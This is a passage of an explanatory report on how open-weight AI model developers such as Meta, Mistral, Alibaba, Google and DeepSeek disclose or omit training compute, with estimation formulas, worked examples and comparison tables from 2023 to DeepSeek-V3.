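# Which open model developers disclose training compute and which omit it

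## What training compute is and the forms in which it is disclosed

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. *Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 viewpoint article in *Communications of the ACM*, put the training compute of the Perceptron, a 1958 neural network, at 7 × 10^5 FLOP and estimated that of OpenAI's GPT-4 at up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twenty orders of magnitude more.

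The number of tokens and the number of parameters largely determine a language model's training compute. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that the model learns to predict. Parameters, or weights, are the values that training adjusts. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of its network into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The weights used to process each token are its active parameters. For example, a model might have 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active for each token.

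Researchers want the training compute figure because they need to know how much compute it takes to repeat a result, and because without it they cannot tell whether one model outperforms another through better methods or larger scale. Buyers can use it as a starting point for estimating energy use and emissions, and the Green Web Foundation has built a directory of the sustainability data in model cards so that people can compare models before choosing one. A European company that fine-tunes someone else's model may also need the original figure, since according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* it takes on a provider's legal obligations if it uses more than one third of the original training compute. Regulators have written compute thresholds into law because compute correlates with capability and risk. *Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance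 of AI, adds that developers can measure compute early and that outsiders can verify it.

### Open-weight and fully open models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer publishes the data and code. A fully open model also comes with its training code and either its training data or enough information to rebuild that data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, uses much the same criteria and considers checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) desirable but not required. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) sorted 41 model releases into two similar groups to audit their documentation.

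*OPEN-1B* (2026) proposes a stricter grade than both. Training is not deterministic, so a published recipe does not prove which computation took place. The paper accompanies a small model released with a record that lets anyone verify every operation on every data sample.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can count the parameters and use the configuration file to work out how many are active. The files do not show how many tokens the model was trained on, or how many chips ran for how long. For an open-weight model, those numbers are public only if the developer states them. A fully open release lets outsiders count the tokens, but a developer can publish all its data and code without stating a compute total.

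### Two ways of estimating the total

The architecture-based method counts the operations that the model's mathematics requires:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per active parameter per token. When the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP. *Estimation*, the methods page for the research group Epoch AI's public database of AI models, gives this rule and counts only the active experts in a mixture-of-experts model. If the developer trains on the same data several times, the tokens are counted each time. The rule leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, mainly the part that grows with the length of the input.

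The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's stated maximum rate, in FLOP per second. (Writers often use "FLOPs" for a count and "FLOP/s" for a rate.) Utilisation is the share of that peak that the run achieves. It is always well under 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. The number of chips multiplied by the hours they run gives accelerator-hours, or GPU-hours when the chips are GPUs, which most developers use.

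By the first formula, a hypothetical model with 10 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. An NVIDIA H100 GPU has a peak of about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation it delivers 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The run would then take about 1.52 billion chip-seconds, or 421,000 GPU-hours, which is about 17 and a half days on a cluster of 1,000 chips. At 30% utilisation, the same number of operations takes 562,000 GPU-hours, so the run takes longer and costs more.

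An outsider usually has to work backwards to training compute from incomplete information. If the developer has published only the 421,000 GPU-hours, the outsider has to estimate utilisation. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs, which puts training compute between 4.5 × 10^23 and 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission (2025) accepts developers' own estimates within a margin of 30%, according to the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Assuming 40% utilisation keeps the estimate within that margin across the whole range.

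Utilisation can fall outside the typical range, however. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reported that training jobs on a group of NVIDIA's own large clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, when 35–50% would be healthy. Those clusters ran all sorts of jobs, so 20% is probably too low an estimate for a flagship model. A developer's own utilisation figure can also be wrong. For one mixture-of-experts job on 288 GPUs, the training software miscounted the model's operations and reported 54% utilisation, while counters on the chips showed 26%.

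The number format is another hidden input, because a chip's peak speed rises when it uses shorter, less precise numbers. For the H800, a relative of the H100, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit formats and 1.513 × 10^15 in an 8-bit format. An outsider who assumes the wrong format is off by a factor of about 1.5.

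A missing token count adds more uncertainty. The Commission's annex covers several language models, most with under 4 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion to 36 trillion tokens. If the outsider knows only that the invented model has 10 billion active parameters, that range gives estimates from 2 × 10^23 to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a factor of eleven. Confusing total with active parameters can cause an error of similar size, but anyone can check an open-weight model's parameter counts against its files.

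When a developer publishes both hours and tokens, each method can be used to check the other. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025) lists this kind of agreement among the ways to verify a declared figure. The check would fail for one example in the Commission's annex, an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 H100-hours. The annex assumes 50% utilisation and arrives at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the first formula, the model would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times the largest dataset in the annex. Either utilisation was far below 50%, or the hours include work besides the model's own training, such as running a larger model for it to learn from.

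### Direct, indirect and partial disclosure

Developers disclose training compute directly when they publish a FLOP total, accelerator-hours, or a chip count together with the length of the run. A FLOP total alone does not show the hardware, the cost or how the developer arrived at the figure. Accelerator-hours leave out utilisation and often the number format. *Please Report Your Compute* is stricter and does not accept hardware and training time as a substitute for FLOP. The invented example suggests that this standard is harsh for a large modern run, where plausible utilisation falls within a fairly narrow range.

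A developer discloses training compute indirectly when it publishes a model's active parameter count and number of training tokens, from which outsiders can estimate FLOP. Outsiders can't work out from these figures alone which chips were used or how much time, energy or money the training took. The token count also normally covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from a large body of text.

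A developer partially discloses training compute when it publishes only the chip type, the number of chips without the training duration, or the ratio of the model's compute to another model's. Readers cannot calculate the total from any of these without outside information, and an estimate based on a ratio is only as accurate as the figure for the other model.

Here is what each would allow an outsider to calculate about the invented model, whose true figure is 6 × 10^23 FLOP:

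| What the developer publishes | Form | What the outsider must guess | Resulting estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^23 FLOP | Direct | What the total covers | 6 × 10^23 |
| 421,000 H100-hours | Direct | Utilisation (30–50%), number format | 4.5–7.5 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 H100s for 17.5 days | Direct | The same, and whether every chip ran throughout | 4.5–7.5 × 10^23 |
| 10 billion active parameters, 10 trillion tokens | Indirect | Any training after the stated tokens | 6 × 10^23 |
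| 1,000 H100s, no duration | Partial | Duration (two weeks to three months), utilisation (40% here) | 4.8 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^24 |
| "Half the compute of our previous model" | Partial | The previous model's compute | None without that figure |

Indirect disclosure does better in this table than two of the direct forms. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because hardware estimates need an assumption about utilisation. But GPU-hours provide evidence of what the machines did, including work that the formula misses.

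Researchers who estimate training compute or cost grade their estimates similarly. Epoch AI labels a figure "confident" (within a factor of three) when the developer reports it or when only utilisation is uncertain, "likely" (within a factor of ten) when there is more ambiguity, and "speculative" (within a factor of about thirty) when the estimate rests almost entirely on plausible ranges. In *AI's Never Just One Thing*, Jernite and Luccioni (2026) use the same labels for estimates of training cost in dollars. They label an estimate confident when the developer gives the cost, or the hardware and running time. When the developer gives only the dataset size, they scale from a similar model with a known cost and label the result likely. They label an estimate speculative if they have to fill in further gaps.

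These numbers can appear in the technical report, the long paper that describes how a developer built and tested a model, or in the model card, the short document published with the weights. Hugging Face, the largest site that hosts open models, defines the card in its *Model Cards* guide as the README file in the model's folder, and asks that it describe training parameters and datasets, among other things. Its template for carbon emissions also has a field for hardware, with "8 v100 GPUs" as the sample entry, so a chip count may appear under an environmental heading. The 370,000 GPU-hours in the Commission's example came from a model card. Islam and Zaman used the technical report as their main source and supplemented it with cards and code repositories. That order is sensible, but a reader who stops at the report can miss a direct disclosure.

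### What a published figure may exclude

A compute figure usually refers to the final training run, meaning the run or runs that produced the released model. Total research compute also includes small-scale experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. Denain and Wu estimated the gap for three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research spending on compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated cost of the models each had released. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%. The margins of error are wide, and excluding one family of models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%. These are shares of spending, and the final run's share of operations is probably higher because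 experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

Jernite and Luccioni write that the main run accounts for at least half of compute expense where developers report the rest. This seems to conflict with Denain and Wu's finding, probably because Jernite and Luccioni count only the costs a developer attributes to one model, whereas Denain and Wu divide by everything the company spent on research computing.

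Other exclusions involve compute that contributed to the released model itself. Many developers train on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. In a newsletter written jointly with staff from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimated that generating this data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, and called that an extreme case. Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", is harder to account for. The student's figure can be tiny because most of the compute went into training the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

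Post-training, the stages after pre-training that teach a model to follow instructions and to reason, also uses compute. For years the amount was negligible compared with pre-training, but Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule fits reinforcement learning poorly because the model spends much of the time generating text, which needs only forward passes.

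Sources disagree on what should count as training compute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an association of large AI companies, would leave out discarded branches, arguing that the final model does not explicitly include anything from them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) says developers should count all the compute a project uses, and notes that the Forum represents industry interests. The European Commission takes a middle position. It counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count. It leaves out failed experiments and the training of both teacher models and the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning.

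These choices change the total more than most guesses about utilisation do. If the invented model had needed an extra 25% for synthetic data and 20% for reinforcement learning, its developer could accurately publish 6 × 10^23 FLOP without them or 8.7 × 10^23 with them.

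## 2023 and 2024: Meta, Google and DeepSeek publish figures while Mistral and Qwen do not

The developers of the main open-weight models differed in what they reported in 2023, and most changed little through 2024. Meta published GPU-hours for each generation of its Llama models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi, gave a FLOP total for its Falcon models, and the Chinese company DeepSeek gave GPU-hours per trillion tokens. Google stated how many chips it used for its Gemma models but not for how long. The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba published only token counts, and the French company Mistral AI published neither token counts nor compute figures.

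### Llama 1 and Llama 2

Meta released the first Llama models in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists the GPU-hours for each, all on NVIDIA's A100, the chip that preceded the H100. The smallest model took 82,432 GPU-hours and the largest 1,022,362. The paper also reports that training the largest model on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 21 days on 2,048 GPUs, at about 380 tokens per second per GPU. The GPU-hours appear in a table of Meta's estimates of the energy use and carbon emissions of training, which also includes figures for two models from 2022, Meta's OPT and the fully open BLOOM.

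The hours and tokens are consistent. The 65B model has 65.2 billion parameters, so the first formula gives 6 × 65.2 × 10^9 × 1.4 × 10^12 = 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An A100 has a peak of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit formats, so 1,022,362 hours at that speed would be 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing the first total by the second gives a utilisation of 48%, near the top of the typical range.

Meta probably calculated the GPU-hours in the table from the measured training speed. At 380 tokens per second per GPU, 1.4 trillion tokens take 1.023 million GPU-hours, within 0.1% of the number in the table. If so, the reported hours leave out the time lost to crashes and restarts.

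Touvron and colleagues also estimated that they had used 2,048 A100s for about five months to develop the models, a figure that developers seldom publish. If the chips ran throughout, that is roughly 7.5 million GPU-hours, of which the four final training runs account for 1.77 million, or 24%. Denain and Wu estimated a similar share for MiniMax (22.6%), though they measured the whole company's spending. Meta did not repeat the estimate for Llama 2. Outside the large companies, *Pythia* (2023) similarly gave separate figures, 136,070 A100-hours for one model of each size and four times as many for everything trained for the paper.

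Meta went on publishing GPU-hours after March 2023, when OpenAI declined to state GPT-4's training compute. That July, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, reported these figures for pre-training on 2 trillion tokens:

| Model | A100-hours | FLOP (first formula) | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 184,320 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | 368,640 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 38% |
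| Llama 2 34B | 1,038,336 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 35% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1,720,320 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 43% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. Their consistency suggests that those figures are correct, because an error in the hours or tokens for one model size would probably have made its utilisation differ noticeably from the others.

Meta's total of 3,311,616 GPU-hours includes the 34B model, which the company held back because it had not had time to finish safety testing. The three released sizes took 2.27 million GPU-hours, so using the total for the public models overstates their compute by 46%. The total also covers only pre-training, although much of the paper is about the fine-tuning that produced the chat versions.

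Meta disclosed less about its training data for Llama 2 than for the first Llama, though its compute reporting stayed much the same. For the first Llama, it listed seven sources and the share of training text from each: 67% from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), 15% from C4 (a cleaned version of that archive), and smaller shares from GitHub, Wikipedia, two collections of books, arXiv and Stack Exchange. For Llama 2, the corresponding entry is "A new mix of publicly available online data".

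### Falcon

The Technology Innovation Institute released its Falcon models during 2023 and documented them in stages. Its card for the 40B model lists the hardware as 384 A100s rented from Amazon's cloud service. In the card for the 180B model, the institute lists "up to 4,096" A100s, gives a start in early 2023, and promises a paper.

That paper came in November. Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, stated training compute in petaFLOP-days. One petaFLOP-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second for 24 hours, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Here are their figures with the conversion:

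| Model | Tokens | Published compute | Converted to FLOP | First formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 1.5 trillion | 730 petaFLOP-days | 6.3 × 10^22 | 6.3 × 10^22 |
| Falcon-40B | 1 trillion | 2,800 petaFLOP-days | 2.4 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Falcon-180B | 3.5 trillion | 43,500 petaFLOP-days | 3.76 × 10^24 | 3.78 × 10^24 |

This is direct disclosure, and Falcon's was the clearest statement of a FLOP total among the large open-weight releases of 2023. But the last two columns agree within 1% for all three models, which suggests that the team multiplied parameters by tokens and did not measure the compute the chips performed. In that case, the total adds little information beyond the token count. Outsiders still have to guess how long the largest run took. At 40% utilisation, 4,096 A100s would need about 85 days.

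Almazrouei and colleagues presented the paper as a response to recent leading models that developers had "scarcely documented", and called Falcon-180B the largest openly documented pre-training run. They also shared more of their data than Meta did by then. Most of Falcon's text came from RefinedWeb, a filtered web dataset of 5 trillion tokens that the institute built, and the institute released 600 billion of those tokens.

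### Mistral 7B, Mixtral and the first Qwen

Mistral AI released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's architecture in detail and compares its test scores with those of Llama 2, but omits the number of training tokens, the chips used and the running time. The acknowledgements thank two suppliers of machines, the cloud company CoreWeave and the operators of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, but do not give the number of machines used.

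The omission stands out because Jiang and colleagues argued that the field should weigh a model's capability, training cost and running cost against one another. They reported on capability and running cost for their own model, but not training cost.

Mistral did not publish a token count for Mistral 7B, so outsiders can only estimate its training compute by assuming a count from models of similar size. Meta trained the smallest Llama on 1 trillion tokens in early 2023, and Google trained Gemma 7B on 6 trillion a year later. With Mistral 7B's 7.3 billion parameters, those counts give 4.4 × 10^22 and 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixfold range. The lower estimate would be about half the training compute of Llama 2 7B, and the higher one would exceed that of Llama 2 13B. Mistral advertised that its model outperformed Llama 2 13B, but without the token count nobody outside the company could tell how much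 of the gain came from better methods and how much from more training.

Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, its first mixture-of-experts model, in December 2023 and published a paper on it in January 2024. *Mixtral of Experts* reports that the model has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token, about a fifth as many as Llama 2 70B uses. That comparison concerns the compute needed to run the model. On training, the paper mentions multilingual data and a context length of 32,000 tokens but again gives no token count or hardware figures. Mistral omitted the same information for a larger version, Mixtral 8x22B, released in April 2024. For both models, Mistral disclosed the active parameter count, which is one of the two figures needed to estimate training compute indirectly.

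Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), which accompanied base and chat models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, lists 2.4 trillion training tokens for the 7B model and 3 trillion for the 14B. By the first formula, these figures imply about 1.0 × 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The report gives no chip type, chip count or GPU-hours.

Neither Mistral nor Qwen published training compute, but they belong in separate categories. An outsider could estimate Qwen-14B's training compute with reasonable confidence but could only guess at Mistral 7B's.

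### Gemma 1 and Gemma 2

Google introduced the Gemma family in February 2024 as open-weight relatives of its commercial Gemini models. It trained them on TPUs (tensor processing units), AI chips it designs itself. *Gemma* (2024) reports that Google used 4,096 TPUv5e chips for the 7B model, in 16 groups of 256, and 512 for the 2B model. The report describes how Google divided the model and the data among the chips, but it doesn't give the number of training days or the chip utilisation.

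Google also stated that it trained the 7B model on 6 trillion tokens. The model has about 8.5 billion parameters despite its name, so training required about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Outsiders can then use the hardware formula to estimate the duration. A TPUv5e has a peak of 1.97 × 10^14 FLOP per second in a 16-bit format, so 4,096 of them at 40% utilisation would have finished in about 11 days. The chip count gives some idea of the size of Google's cluster, but without a stated duration it doesn't narrow the estimate of training compute.

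Google had published much more two years earlier. *LaMDA* (2022), its paper on a conversational model that it did not release for download, gives the full calculation: 1,024 TPUv3 chips, 57.7 days, a speed of 1.23 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 56.5% utilisation, for a total of 3.55 × 10^23 FLOP. Gemma 7B used about as much compute as LaMDA, so Google had already fully documented a run of this size and chose to give less detail for its open models.

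In the summer of 2024, *Gemma 2* again gave chip counts without training durations. The 2B model used 512 TPUv5e chips, the 9B used 4,096 of the older TPUv4 and the 27B used 6,144 of the faster TPUv5p. The models were trained on 2 trillion, 8 trillion and 13 trillion tokens. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), which used the two smaller models, also lists these token counts. For the 27B model, the parameter and token counts imply 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or about three weeks on its cluster at 40% utilisation.

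For the two smaller models, the formula leaves out part of the computation. Google trained them by distillation, in which a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. The teacher has to process the text too, which takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. If the teacher was the size of the 27B model, its passes over 2 trillion tokens would have taken 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 3.1 × 10^22 for training the 2B student. An estimate from the student's parameters and tokens would then include less than a quarter of the computation, even without counting the teacher's own training.

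### DeepSeek-V2

In May 2024, DeepSeek reported compute in an unusual form, as GPU-hours per trillion training tokens. *DeepSeek-V2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active, trained on 8.1 trillion tokens. To show how efficient the design was, the company compared it with DeepSeek 67B, the dense model it had released a few months earlier. On its H800 cluster, each trillion tokens took 300,600 GPU-hours for the older model and 172,800 for the new one, or 42.5% fewer.

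DeepSeek gave no total for the run in that comparison, but readers can calculate it by multiplying 172,800 GPU-hours per trillion tokens by 8.1 trillion tokens, which gives 1.40 million GPU-hours. Publishing the rate therefore amounts to direct disclosure. The rate is also more informative than a total would have been, because it lets readers compare two designs that ran on the same chips.

The number of operations fell much further than the number of hours. DeepSeek 67B uses 67 billion parameters for each token and DeepSeek-V2 uses 21 billion, so by the first formula the new model needed 69% fewer FLOP per token. The hours fell by only 42.5% because the chips worked less efficiently:

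| Model | FLOP per trillion tokens | H800-hours per trillion tokens | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B | 4.0 × 10^23 | 300,600 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 172,800 | 20% |

A mixture-of-experts model has to send tokens back and forth between chips that hold different experts, which probably explains much of the difference in utilisation. Assuming 40% utilisation is therefore not safe for this kind of model. For DeepSeek-V2, an estimate from GPU-hours at 40% utilisation gives 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice the 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP calculated from its parameters and training tokens.

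### Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 with a model card and no paper. In the card, Meta reported 1.3 million H100-hours of pre-training for the 8B model and 6.4 million for the 70B, on "over 15 trillion" tokens. In July, Meta released Llama 3.1, which added a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Meta published more about this model's compute than any other developer did for a large open-weight model in 2023 or 2024.

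The technical report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states that Meta pre-trained the 405B model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 15.6 trillion tokens, using up to 16,384 H100s. It does not give GPU-hours, but Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers all three sizes, lists 30.84 million for the 405B model.

Meta's report gives a FLOP total because Meta set a compute budget before the training run and used it to decide how large the model should be. Its researchers first trained many small models, on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, and found the best combination of parameters and tokens at each budget. They then extended the trend to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta chose 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens because the trend also showed that small departures from the optimum barely affect performance at this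 scale.

The completed run matches the plan. By the first formula, 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 is 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP. At the H100's peak speed in the 16-bit format that Meta used, the published hours would come to almost three times as much:

30.84 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 = 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP at peak speed

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 1.10 × 10^26 = 35% utilisation

That utilisation is within the typical range, so the report and the model card are consistent, but it is lower than what Meta measured. The report lists 43% on 8,192 GPUs (430 trillion FLOP per second per GPU), 41% on 16,384 GPUs (400 trillion), and 38% during training on long inputs (380 trillion).

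Two things could explain the gap. The first formula leaves out some computation, mainly attention, in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. NVIDIA's benchmarking guide for the same model gives 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for one sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the formula's 1.99 × 10^16. Over 15.6 trillion tokens, NVIDIA's count comes to 4.13 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 28.7 million GPU-hours at 400 trillion FLOP per second per GPU.

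That is 93% of the published hours, and interruptions can explain the rest. Over a 54-day stretch, Meta's engineers logged 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty GPU memory, among many others, and reported that the system spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. This comparison assumes that Meta counted attention when it measured utilisation, as the definition it cites does, and that the middle speed is representative. Even so, the tokens, speed and hours were published separately and agree to within a few per cent, so a developer that misstated one would have had to adjust the others to match.

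Outsiders who had only Meta's GPU-hours and assumed 40% utilisation would have estimated 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 16% too high but well within the European Commission's 30% margin. With only the chip count, they would have had to guess the training duration, which Meta did not state in days. The 30.84 million GPU-hours would take 78 days on 16,384 chips if all of them ran throughout, and longer if they did not.

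The smaller Llama models are a warning against trusting that result too far. The same calculation, with 15 trillion tokens, gives much lower utilisation for them:

| Model | H100-hours | FLOP (first formula) | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.3 million | 7.2 × 10^23 | 16% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.4 million | 6.3 × 10^24 | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 7.2 × 10^23 | 14% |
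| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 6.3 × 10^24 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | 35% |

Attention makes up a larger share of the work in a small model, but counting it would raise Llama 3.1 8B's utilisation only to about 18%. Either these runs used the chips inefficiently or the hours include work other than pre-training. The model cards give some support to the second explanation. Meta labelled the hours "pretraining" in April and "training" in July, when the figures for both sizes were about a tenth higher. The July card mentions fine-tuning, annotation and evaluation on the same infrastructure but does not make clear whether the hours cover them. However, the April hours also imply low utilisation, and their label excludes fine-tuning. Whatever the cause, estimating the 8B model's training compute from its GPU-hours at 40% utilisation would give a figure almost three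 times too high.

Even for the 405B model, the published total covers pre-training alone. Meta described several rounds of post-training, in which the model learned from human feedback and from its own filtered answers, but did not give the compute for them. It gave the range of compute budgets for the small-scale experiments but not their total.

Adding up the GPU-hours of several models in one model card later caused some confusion. When Meta released Llama 3.3, a single 70B model, in December 2024, Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted its card as giving 39.3 million GPU-hours. That is exactly the total for the three Llama 3.1 models and more than five times the figure for the 70B model among them. A reader who took it as the figure for Llama 3.3 alone would have concluded that Meta had used more compute to train a 70B model than to train the 405B.

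### Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and the difference between data and compute

Alibaba continued to publish token counts rather than compute figures as its models grew. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) has no heading for hardware and gives no GPU-hours. It lists 7 trillion training tokens for most of the models, including the largest, the 72B, which implies about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for that model.

The Qwen team built Qwen2-57B-A14B, a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion active parameters, from the finished 7B model and then trained it on another 4.5 trillion tokens. That second stage took 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the first formula. Training the 7B model had already taken 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so counting only the 4.5 trillion tokens would miss more than two fifths of the compute used to produce the final weights.

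For Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, the dataset grew to "up to 18 trillion tokens". Papers that used the models repeat the phrase, including *MultiMed-ST* (2025), a study of medical speech translation. "Up to" does not make clear whether every model size was trained on the full amount. If the 72B model was, its training took 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter more than Llama 3.1 70B. Outsiders could therefore compare the two models' training compute, even though only Meta had published a figure. They could not compare chip hours, efficiency or cost, because they did not know which chips Alibaba had used.

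The table below shows what each developer had published about its main models by the end of 2024. In the FLOP column, the figures for Falcon-180B and Llama 3.1 405B come from their developers, and the others are estimates made with the first formula.

| Model | Tokens | Hardware and compute published | Form | FLOP | Training data published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | 1.4 trillion | 1.02 million A100-hours | Direct | 5.5 × 10^23 | Seven named sources with shares |
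| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion | 1.72 million A100-hours | Direct | 8.4 × 10^23 | "Publicly available" mix |
| Falcon-180B | 3.5 trillion | 43,500 petaFLOP-days; up to 4,096 A100s | Direct | 3.8 × 10^24 | Main source described, extract released |
| Qwen-14B | 3 trillion | None | Indirect | 2.5 × 10^23 | Broad types of text |
| Mistral 7B | Not stated | None | None | Unknown | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Not stated | None | None | Unknown | "Multilingual" only |
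| Gemma 7B | 6 trillion | 4,096 TPUv5e, no duration | Indirect, partial | 3.1 × 10^23 | Broad types of text |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 8.1 trillion | 172,800 H800-hours per trillion tokens | Direct | 1.0 × 10^24 | Broad types of text |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13 trillion | 6,144 TPUv5p, no duration | Indirect, partial | 2.1 × 10^24 | Broad types of text |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP; 30.84 million H100-hours | Direct | 3.8 × 10^25 | Shares by type, no list of sources |
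| Qwen2.5-72B | Up to 18 trillion | None | Indirect | 7.8 × 10^24 | Broad types of text |

Model size does not explain which developers disclose training compute. Llama 1 7B and Mistral 7B are about the same size, but Meta published compute figures and Mistral did not. Nationality does not explain it either, at least in this period, since DeepSeek and Alibaba are both Chinese and only DeepSeek published GPU-hours.

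How much a developer disclosed about its data also does not predict whether it disclosed its compute. Alibaba reported the size of its dataset and the types of text in it for every generation, which is more than Mistral did, but like Mistral it did not disclose its hardware. Meta published compute figures for the 405B model but did not name its data sources, as it had done for Llama 1. It did describe its filters at length and disclosed that about 50% of the tokens were general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. The European Open Source AI Index, which assesses how open AI models are, found no datasheet for Llama 3.1 and concluded that "nothing is known" about its data. That is too harsh, because the technical report gives these shares, though they are not enough to rebuild the dataset. The index also noted that the energy figures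 are in the model card but not in the paper. The GPU-hours are in the same table as the energy figures, so an assessor who relied on the paper could not have used them to check the FLOP total and utilisation, even though this was the best-documented run of the period.

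## DeepSeek's training cost table and the reporting that followed it

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and published a table of its training costs, which totaled $5.576 million. A month later, journalists and investors were quoting that total as the cost of a different model, DeepSeek-R1.

### The table and its exclusions

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s. The table gives the GPU-hours for three stages and converts them to dollars at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour:

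| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per hour | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million | 95.6% |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million | 4.3% |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million | 0.2% |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million | |

In the second stage, DeepSeek trained the model to handle inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Meta's total for Llama 2 covered only pre-training, so DeepSeek's table was more complete in this respect.

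The pre-training figure is exactly 14.8 trillion tokens multiplied by the rate DeepSeek gives, 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. DeepSeek therefore probably calculated the figure this way, as Meta seems to have done for the first Llama, and left out any idle time. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint, which suggests that it lost little work.

The dollar column is the GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price. DeepSeek describes the cluster as its own, so the total estimates what renting the same chips would cost, not what DeepSeek spent. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed price. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to V3 and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10% below DeepSeek's figure. But its predicted cost is only $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's, because it assumes roughly $1.16 per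 GPU-hour.

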